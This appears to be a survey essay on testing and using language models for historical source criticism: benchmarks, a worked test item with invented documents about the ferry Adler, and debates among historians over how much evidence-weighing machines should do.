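Qwen3-235B scored highest of 18 models from 2025 on the three tasks that did not involve writing an examination essay, with 28.1 out of 100. Twelve of the others scored below 20 or failed to produce a valid result.

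The models did worst at integrating different viewpoints, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a failure to resolve conflicts between historical records. Most models met 12% or fewer of the criteria for this skill, and none met more than 23%. The finding rests on only 97 criteria, but it is consistent across models. By contrast, 59% of all criteria concern organising facts, so the total score mostly reflects knowledge of an obscure subject.

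About 20 history professors and doctoral students provided a human baseline. Those who could consult references did far better than the leading models at explaining terms and stating facts, but the models were competitive on historical reasoning. Retrieval did not close the gap, as the seven closed models averaged 20.2 with retrieved documents and 23.1 when the prompt told them to act as historians. Gao and colleagues blame the shortage of good ancient material in the collections they searched.

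### Finding the sources in a news story

A system has to identify the witnesses in a text before it can count them. *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, Shi and Fang, Santa Clara University, February 2026) tests this skill. In 43 news articles, trained students marked 645 statements that the reporter had taken from a source. For each statement, they recorded the source's type, name, title and justification (the words that explain why the source is in the story). Thirteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, did the same task with their reasoning modes switched off.

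| Element | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Sourced statement | 61.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 83.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Type of source | 88.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93.5% (ChatGPT-4o) |
| Name | 79.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 89.8% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Title | 79.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 89.5% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Justification | 27.9% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 56.2% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |

The models handled direct quotations well but missed vaguer attributions. Three models overlooked a sentence beginning "Several of them said", about people confused by a series of arrests. A system that misses such a sentence omits those witnesses.

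The justification is the element closest to internal criticism, because it often explains how a person came to know something. The low scores are therefore a bad sign, but they are hard to interpret. About half of the statements had no justification in the article. If the scoring gives credit for correctly leaving the field empty, a model that always left it empty would score about 50%, which is more than most of the models scored.

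### When several passages are correct

Many tests of retrieval and citation assume that each fact has one correct location. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 420 questions from two such tests on long documents with charts and tables. One question asks what share of voters had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, is in a chart on page 7, which the test marks as the correct location. It also appears in the text of that page and twice on page 34, but a system that cites page 34 gets no credit.

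In one test, 19.5% of questions had an exact copy of a required fact outside the marked location. In the other, an unmarked passage or image could supply a required fact by itself in 28% of questions. The effects on scores were substantial:

- On questions with a copy on another page, the test underestimated how often four search programs ranked a correct page first, by 13 to 24 percentage points.
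- Giving credit for copies reversed 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 competitive systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th place, and a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th. The original scoring had favoured systems that cited every copy over those that cited one sufficient passage.

Copies also interfere with tests of faithful citation. A common test hides the marked passage and checks whether the answer changes. Yuan and colleagues did this, then hid every copy they knew of. Among correct answers to questions with a copy in the input, 41% to 56% stayed the same after the first step but changed after the second. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 94% of 32 correct answers stayed the same after the first step and 53% after the second. A researcher who hid only the marked passage would wrongly conclude that many of these answers did not depend on the document. Abbas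 and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the date in every passage. Hiding all the copies still does not show which one the model read.

Similar documents can also make search harder. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) split documents into single facts and tracked which documents repeated each fact. On questions that need four pieces of evidence, a strong retrieval program scored 66.4% with general Wikipedia text but only 5.0% to 27.9% with financial, legal and patent documents. Scores fell further where documents were more alike, though repeated facts sometimes gave the program another way to reach the evidence.

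Yuan and colleagues recommend marking as correct every passage that states a given fact. This makes tests of retrieval and support fairer, but source criticism also requires knowing which passages share an origin. A reader can find the figure of 92% on either page 7 or page 34, but the two pages count as one witness because they go back to the same source. Each passage therefore needs one label for the facts it states and another for its origin.

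### A worked test item

Suppose a test asks whether the river ferry *Adler* sank on the night of 12 March 1871, and supplies six invented documents:

- a letter of 13 March from a woman who watched the ferry go down
- a reprint of her letter in a local newspaper
- a second newspaper's reprint, copied from the first
- a memoir of 1902, whose author was abroad at the time and recalls reading the news in the local paper
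- a telegram from the harbour office, dated 12 March 1871, on a form that the telegraph company first printed in 1880
- the ledger of a salvage firm, whose clerk recorded wages on 13 March for men he had sent to the wreck of the ferry "lost last night".

The right count is two independent witnesses, the letter-writer and the clerk. The reprints and the memoir depend on the letter, the telegram is a forgery, and the clerk got his information from his own men.

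The count alone is a poor measure of the model's reasoning. A model that answers "three" may have treated the memoir as a separate witness or accepted the telegram. A model can also reach the correct answer, "two", through faulty reasoning if it counts the letter and the telegram and dismisses the ledger as irrelevant. The test should therefore score three tasks separately.

For **recognition**, the model answers one question about each of the five documents other than the letter. Does each reprint come from the letter? Did the memoir's author see the event? Is the telegram genuine? Did the clerk rely on the letter? The score is the share of correct answers.

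For **grouping**, the model sorts the documents by origin and sets aside any forgery. Six documents form 15 pairs, and six of those pairs share an origin, because the letter, the two reprints and the memoir belong together. Two measures capture different mistakes:

grouping recall = same-origin pairs that the model puts together / all same-origin pairs

grouping precision = same-origin pairs that the model puts together / all pairs that it puts together

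A model that puts the memoir in its own group finds three of the six pairs, so its recall is 0.5 and its precision is 1. A model that puts all six documents in one group has a recall of 1 and a precision of 6/15, or 0.4. The test scores separately whether a model sets the telegram aside.

For the **final judgement**, the model estimates the probability that the ferry sank that night. Nobody knows the correct figure, but the researchers can compare the model's estimates for different sets of documents:

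copy effect = P(all six documents) − P(letter and ledger)

witness effect = P(letter and ledger) − P(letter alone)

The copy effect should be close to zero and the witness effect clearly positive. The test needs both measures because a model that ignored all the evidence would also have a copy effect of zero.

A model could pass the first two tasks and fail the third. Suppose again that the claim has a 10% chance of being true beforehand and that each independent witness multiplies the odds by 4, so the letter and ledger together raise the probability to 64%. A model might answer every recognition question correctly and group the documents perfectly, but then treat the five genuine documents as five independent reports and estimate the probability at 99%, a copy effect of 35 points. GPT-5.5 made a similar error with papers from one medical trial.

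The three tasks should run in separate conversations, since the recognition questions hint at how to make the final judgement. In an additional run, the model could group the documents and then judge the claim in the same conversation. If the copy effect disappeared, a designer could fix the problem by requiring the model to group documents before judging.

Researchers can also make variants of a test item by changing one detail. If the memoir's author had stood on the riverbank and written from his own memory, there would be three witnesses. If the claim were that 31 people drowned, and only the letter and its copies gave that number, there would be only one witness. A model that had just learned to answer "two" would fail these variants.

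### Problems with such a test

**Experts may disagree about the correct answer.** One of Wineburg's historians, a specialist on Japan, read the word "peasants" in a diary by the president of Yale as a sign of class prejudice. Wineburg points out that the word could simply mean people who worked the land, although it had also been an insult since at least 1550, and he leaves the question open. Gao and colleagues discarded questions too contested to have stable scoring criteria, which makes scores more consistent but removes many of the cases where weighing sources matters most.

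A test could keep these cases by having several historians answer independently and giving partial credit:

credit = experts who gave the model's answer / experts who gave the most common answer

If seven of ten historians count two witnesses and the other three count three, a model that answers "three" gets 3/7 of the mark. The historians should also write down their reasons, so that a reviewer can tell a defensible minority view from a mistake.

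An LLM judge may share the faults of the model it grades. If both treat copies as confirmation, the judge will accept the error. Gao and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 as their judge because its marks agreed best with those of historians, with a correlation of 0.77 on 50 sampled questions. A version of DeepSeek-R1 then came second among the 18 models. It may have deserved that place, but the experiment cannot rule out bias in its favour. The worked item avoids the problem because an ordinary program can mark a count, a grouping or a probability. For written explanations, researchers could use judges from several developers and have a historian review the answers on which the judges disagree.

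Human marking schemes can fail too. In the Polish examination, essays that argued the wrong side of a question averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that argued the right side.

**Models may have memorised the documents.** The Polish papers and their official answers are online, and so are many accounts of Lexington and the Donation of Constantine. Trzoss and colleagues note that models did worst on the most specialised questions about communist Poland, which would be unexpected if they had memorised the answers. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models may still have memorised the answers to the easier questions.

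One remedy is to ask the model each question without the documents first and discard any it can already answer. Another is to invent the documents, like those about the *Adler*, or to use unpublished papers from an archive. Invented documents have a known origin, so they also reduce disagreement among experts. But a modern author may make a forgery too easy to spot or leave out the small irregularities of real records. A good test would include some documents of each kind and report the results separately.

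**Expert labels take a lot of work.** Six historians each wrote 100 of the Chinese examination questions, at least one other historian reviewed each question, and two senior historians then checked them all. Gao and colleagues tried using language models to help write the reference answers, but found the models too unreliable.

Simpler labels need less expertise. Vincent and colleagues' student annotators agreed closely on a sample of 100 statements (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was at least 0.88 on every element). Students could therefore mark who is speaking, and historians could judge authenticity and dependence.

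Yuan and colleagues had Claude label all 420 questions, and two people independently checked 60 of them. The two reviewers agreed almost perfectly with each other (κ = 0.93), and they found copies in 4 of the 30 questions that Claude had labelled as having none. Reviewers therefore need to check the cases where a model found no copies as well as those where it found some. Two small open models that Yuan and colleagues tried as judges did worse, missing 13 and 24 of 49 copies that restated a text passage as an image or the reverse.

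Companion items reduce the work further, because a historian can check one set of documents and approve several small changes to it. But the versions are not independent. Ten versions of each of 20 items make 200 questions but only 20 separate cases, and researchers should calculate the uncertainty of the scores accordingly.

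## Should machines be held to historians' standards?

A test like the one about the *Adler* assumes that the historian's way of weighing evidence is correct. Historians and the builders of retrieval systems disagree about how closely a machine should follow that method and how much of the work it should be given.

### How much should the machine do?

Schlichtkrull argues that models should follow the best practice of historians, journalists and other experts who handle untrustworthy sources. These experts use several sources, tell readers about each one's reliability and tendency, and explain disagreements. He cites the International Fact-Checking Network, which requires its members to disclose a source's interests if readers might reasonably think those interests affected the evidence. Naming the source is not enough, because few readers know what each publisher stands to gain. In preliminary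 experiments, Schlichtkrull saw a popular chatbot generate text denying war crimes after relying on Syrian state news.

He does not want the machine to decide what is true. He objects to systems that remove documents that a model classifies as unfactual, because such systems assume a single source of truth. He also warns against using his background checks for automated content moderation.

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann want historians to keep making the judgements themselves. They call a model's output *Zwischentexte* (intermediate texts), proposals that the historian must verify, dispute or develop. They had Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 write such texts from 65 letters to *Der Spiegel*, then checked some of the claims. One text quoted a letter about the magazine creating near-panic as evidence of a change of mood in 1964. The quotation was accurate, but the writer was complaining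 that *Der Spiegel* spread panic in one article and played down the danger in another, so his letter is better evidence of an argument about the press than of his own fear.

The models also took "Rationalisierung" to mean automation or technological unemployment. For readers in the 1950s, the word also recalled the rationalisation movement of the Weimar Republic. That context was not explained in the letters, but a historian who knew the period could supply it.

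Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann would let an agent work alone on tasks with clear right answers, such as finding duplicate documents. Piotr Jaskulski divides the work similarly in *From enthusiasm to disappointment and back again*, a survey from the Polish Academy of Sciences' Institute of History. He assigns transcription and preliminary classification to machines and leaves synthesis and the assessment of reliability to people.

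A recent case suggests that machines can do more. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) describes how Humphries, a historian, asked the model who drew an anonymous sketchbook of a journey from Montreal to Fort William in 1808. Humphries had spent many hours on the question without success. GPT-6.2 Astra identified the artist, Chabot, in 22 minutes. It also found a little-known source in a paper archive and correctly predicted that it would confirm the answer.

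Some readers doubted that the case was typical of historical research. In *The Implications of Fast History* (2026), Humphries replies that two public historians, Abe Zettek and Shawn Patterson, had been working on the same problem and had identified Chabot two years earlier. They had not published their result or posted it online, so the model probably did not copy it. Their agreement with the model is therefore good evidence that its reasoning was sound. But this question had one answer that a single document could confirm, unlike the question of when West Germans began to fear computers.

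### Voices that go missing

Other historians worry more about what the machine leaves out. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes a test with the diary of Setsuko S., a 16-year-old Japanese student who wrote about the Battle of Saipan from the Japanese countryside in August 1944. A *Time* reporter had described mass suicides by civilians, Japanese newspapers had exaggerated the American reports, and Setsuko dramatised them further in a diary she kept as homework. Her entry is poor evidence of what happened on Saipan, but it shows how the news reached one young civilian and what she made of it.

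Setsuko's diary is not online. Sand asked three chatbots what she had said about Saipan. Gemini Pro described her as a typist on the island and attributed to her a line from an unidentified soldier's diary that popular websites often quote. It also said she was growing disillusioned, although her entry ends with a vow to be as strong as the women who had died. ChatGPT invented quotations. DeepSeek reported no known public record of the diary.

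Sand calls the main fault the "lowest common denominator problem". Most English-language pages that connect Japan with Saipan are about the battle, so the chatbots placed Setsuko in it. Sand fears that popular accounts will drown out less common voices in this way.

One question to three chatbots is a small test, and Sand hesitates to generalise from it. Sand's suggestion that invention is fundamental to the design of generative AI is too strong, since DeepSeek invented nothing and Claude Opus 4.8 often declined to supply references it did not know. The concern about popular sources is harder to dismiss, because a system that quoted only real pages could still give a user just the most common account of Saipan.

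Historians have a rule against treating majority opinion as verification. Fischer (1970), in *Historians' Fallacies*, calls breaking it the "fallacy of the prevalent proof", and he applies the rule to expert opinion too. One historian wrote that "every historian of the period knows" that working mothers in early industrial England commonly gave their babies laudanum, but Fischer knew of no study that had established it. The rule is stricter than most users need, since agreement among experts who have examined the evidence separately is a good reason to believe a claim.

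Waddington compares training data to an archive. People decided what to record, what to digitise and which institutions to believe, and the resulting gaps carry over into the model. In June 2025 she asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four answers left out Indigenous practices, although mainstream environmental research documents them extensively. A newer model's answer had the same gap in March 2026. When she asked why, the models' replies included an apology and the missing material but no explanation. After a second challenge, one model's reply was that it had "defaulted to a conventional Western forestry framework". By Waddington's own argument, that explanation is no more reliable than the rest of the model's output.

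The test would be stronger with a comparison, such as how often textbook introductions to forestry omit the same subject. Every short answer omits something, and there is no agreed list of what an answer on forest management must contain.

Omissions are easier to establish when the original is at hand. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes using a model to read registers from the royal prison in nineteenth-century Havana. The model read the handwriting quickly and mostly accurately. Its typical error was to skip something, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the line recording a prisoner's death. A reader can discover an invented detail by checking it, but nothing in a transcription shows that a line is missing. Tests of citation support also miss omissions, because they check only the statements in an answer.

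### Do historians have a standard?

Historians agree on general principles but have no fixed code of proof. They do not even agree on what kind of discipline history is. Maza writes in *Facts or Fictions* that historians asked whether they are social scientists or humanists most often answer "both". If historians cannot agree on rules for themselves, imposing their rules on machines may seem arbitrary.

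Fischer describes a dispute that shows how deep the disagreement goes. Many textbooks report that on the night before asking Congress to declare war in 1917, President Woodrow Wilson told the journalist Frank Cobb that war would destroy tolerance and free speech at home. The historian J. S. Auerbach argued that Wilson probably never said it:

- The story first appeared in 1924, in a book by John Heaton. He had it from two men who said they had heard it from Cobb.
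- No record shows that Cobb visited the White House that night.
- Some of the phrases sound later than 1917.

Fischer replies that these points show only that the story could be false. Second-hand testimony can be true, a missing record of a visit does not prove there was no visit, and a few doubtful phrases do not discredit the substance. He adds that Wilson reportedly expressed similar fears to Josephus Daniels early in 1917, but admits that this evidence is also imperfect because Daniels published it long afterwards.

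The two historians reach opposite conclusions after asking the same questions about who told whom, how much time had passed, and whether the words fit what else is known of Wilson. They disagree about how much doubt is enough to reject the story. A system could therefore be expected to show the chain from Wilson to Heaton, and to report the missing record and the parallel in Daniels, without having to side with Fischer.

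Historians' shared principles were also definite enough for a court to use. David Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, for describing him as a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence. English libel law required them to prove it. In 2000 the judge, Charles Gray, found in their favour after comparing Irving's work with what an "objective historian" would have done. He did not set out a formal test, but Schneider (2001), in *Past Imperfect*, derives seven rules from his judgment and from the evidence of the historian Richard Evans. A historian must

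- treat sources with appropriate reservations
- give serious consideration to evidence on the other side before dismissing it
- treat the evidence even-handedly, without picking only what suits the argument
- mark speculation clearly
- not mistranslate documents or mislead by leaving parts out
- question the authenticity of every account, including the convenient ones
- take the motives of historical actors into account.

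These rules are clear enough to expose serious misconduct, though they would not settle the dispute between Fischer and Auerbach. Most of them apply directly to a machine. A model that drops a "probably" breaks the rule on speculation, and a transcription that leaves out a prisoner's death can break the rule on omissions.

Schneider also explains why the tests that American courts use for expert evidence fit history badly. Under one test, a method should have a known error rate, which is hard to supply for a historian. Researchers can run a retrieval system on thousands of questions and count its mistakes, so in this respect a standard is easier to enforce on a machine.

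### Rules in neighbouring professions

Other professions also have rules for weighing sources, and some of them conflict with the historian's.

| Profession | If only one source makes a claim | If sources disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Historian | Attributes the claim to that source | Looks for the cause and may reject one or both |
| Journalist with a two-source rule | Waits for a second, independent source | Keeps investigating or reports both versions |
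| Systematic reviewer | Reports the study and how uncertain its result is | Often averages comparable results, giving more weight to the more precise studies |

Requiring a second source is reasonable for journalists, who can often telephone another witness. The same requirement would force historians of the Peloponnesian War to discard much of Thucydides, because they can't question another witness. Metales and colleagues' rule of accepting only claims from two separate copy chains has the same drawback, as does the reward that Zhao, Hao and colleagues designed.

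The two-source rule also ignores how likely a claim was to begin with. Suppose again that each independent source multiplies the odds by 4. A claim with a 50% chance of being true reaches 80% after one source, but the journalist must still wait for a second. A claim with a 1% chance reaches only 14% after two sources, yet the journalist can publish it under the rule. Good editors make exceptions in both cases, but a program that only counts sources will not.

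Systematic reviewers count several reports of one study once, much as historians do with copies. But they also average results, which Langlois and Seignobos forbid for conflicting statements. The accounts of two witnesses who name different culprits can't be averaged, but averaging makes sense when results differ partly by chance. If one trial finds that a drug prevents two migraine days a month and an equally large trial finds four, three is a reasonable estimate. Counting a second paper from the first trial as a new study would lower the estimate to about 2.7.

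A retrieval system may receive all these kinds of questions in one day. It should follow the reviewer on medical questions, and it may do well to wait for a second source on a breaking story. The historian's practice of naming a lone source suits questions where further evidence is unlikely to appear.

### Is it worth the time?

Most people who ask a chatbot for a date just want the date. Even archives now offer quick answers, through assistants that apply RAG to their own documents. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history* discusses these assistants. Full source criticism can be very expensive. Penguin spent £2.5 million on a research project that included a team of historians checking Irving's books.

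The effort can depend on what is at stake. A check is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the unchecked answer is wrong, d is the share of wrong answers that the check corrects, L is the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c is the cost of the check. If 5% of answers are wrong and the check corrects half of them, it pays when a mistake would cost more than 40 times as much as the check. A three-minute check, about as long as TRACE takes, is then worthwhile if a mistake would cost the user more than two hours. That rules out most trivia and includes most questions about medicines. The difficulty is that a system seldom knows why the user is asking.

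Some parts of source criticism add almost no reading time. "Coleman thought 757–767 most likely" is only slightly longer than the date alone. Leaving out source criticism can also shift the work to the user. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, some participants who weren't given a background check on a publisher searched the internet for the same information.

### Whose voices does a ranking favour?

A machine that ranks sources may entrench the advantage of official sources. Models already tend to favor government agencies over private individuals, and a fixed table of weights would turn that tendency into a rule. This would most disadvantage groups that left few published documents.

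However, historians do not accept official documents at face value. Sanjurjo studies people whom the Spanish empire recorded mainly to control and punish them. The Havana registers are official, and they may be the only written trace of a prisoner. A historian uses them but asks what the clerk was there to record and what he had no reason to write down. The objection therefore holds against ranking sources by type of institution, but it is much weaker against examining each source's tendency.

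Refusing to rank does not solve the problem either, because every retrieval system has to choose a few passages. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) shows how suddenly that choice can change. The discussion site Reddit supplied an average of 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers in July and early August 2026, but 0.52% by mid-August. The decline began on the day ChatGPT changed how it sends out searches, though nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain what caused it. Reddit is one of the largest collections of ordinary people's conversations, so the decline removed many unofficial voices without any announced decision to favour official ones.

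Klonick and DiResta point out that newspapers and libraries were never neutral, but readers could usually see which institution had selected the material. Published criteria would give users of a retrieval system something similar to examine and dispute, but would not recover sources that were never digitised. Jaskulski notes that such sources become "invisible" to models, and that models have scored worse on the history of Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. At most, a system can state which collections it searched, so that readers know where else to look.

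### Will readers stop checking?

A system that appears to check its sources may persuade users that they do not need to check them. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that people increasingly rely on a model to find and weigh evidence, then treat its single answer as a primary source of truth. Better source criticism could strengthen this habit by making the answers more trustworthy.

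Schlichtkrull's experiment gives the worry some support, since the participants who searched for themselves did so when they had no background check. An accurate check saves them the effort, but if the check is wrong, they may not discover the error. This evidence, however, comes from conversations with a few language-technology researchers after the experiment, and Schlichtkrull did not measure how often people searched.

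Showing more of the evidence may not help. *Search Arena* found that irrelevant citations also attracted users, which suggests that many did not read them. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann see HistoRAG's manual approval step as useful friction because it makes historians choose their sources consciously, but its benefit is untested.

Waddington observes that mainly experts notice a model's failures, and they need the model least. She responds by teaching a nine-week seminar series at the University of Leeds, in which students compare models' answers with published scholarship and see how the wording of a question changes the result. This may produce more careful users, but it cannot reach most people who use chatbots. Without a machine's imperfect source criticism, they would often have none.

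### Judging sources or laying them out

Schlichtkrull and HistoRAG disagree less than their language suggests. Both want a machine to gather evidence about sources and give reasons that a person can dispute, but they differ over who makes the final judgement. Schlichtkrull gives the background check to a model so that it can write a better answer, while in HistoRAG, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann give the documents and the judge's reasons to a historian.

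Even HistoRAG leaves some judgements to the machine. When Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann selected the 65 letters, the system automatically kept passages that the LLM judge had scored from 7 to 10 and excluded those from 0 to 2. The historian reviewed only the passages in between. If the judge had wrongly given a relevant letter a score of 1, the system would have excluded it without anyone reading it. Laying out the material always involves selection, so a system cannot avoid judging altogether.

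Better models would settle only part of this disagreement. If they assessed reliability as well as historians do, differences in skill would give little reason to reserve that task for people. But Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann also argue that somebody must answer for a historical argument, and that historians cannot answer for choices nobody showed them. Sand's and Waddington's concerns would remain too, because a model cannot assess a diary that is missing from the collection, however well it judges sources.

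The right division of work also depends on the reader. A historian of the papacy who asks about the Donation of Constantine may want Coleman's and Renna's arguments side by side, with no verdict. Someone who has found the bare translation online and believes Constantine wrote it needs to know first that it is a forgery.
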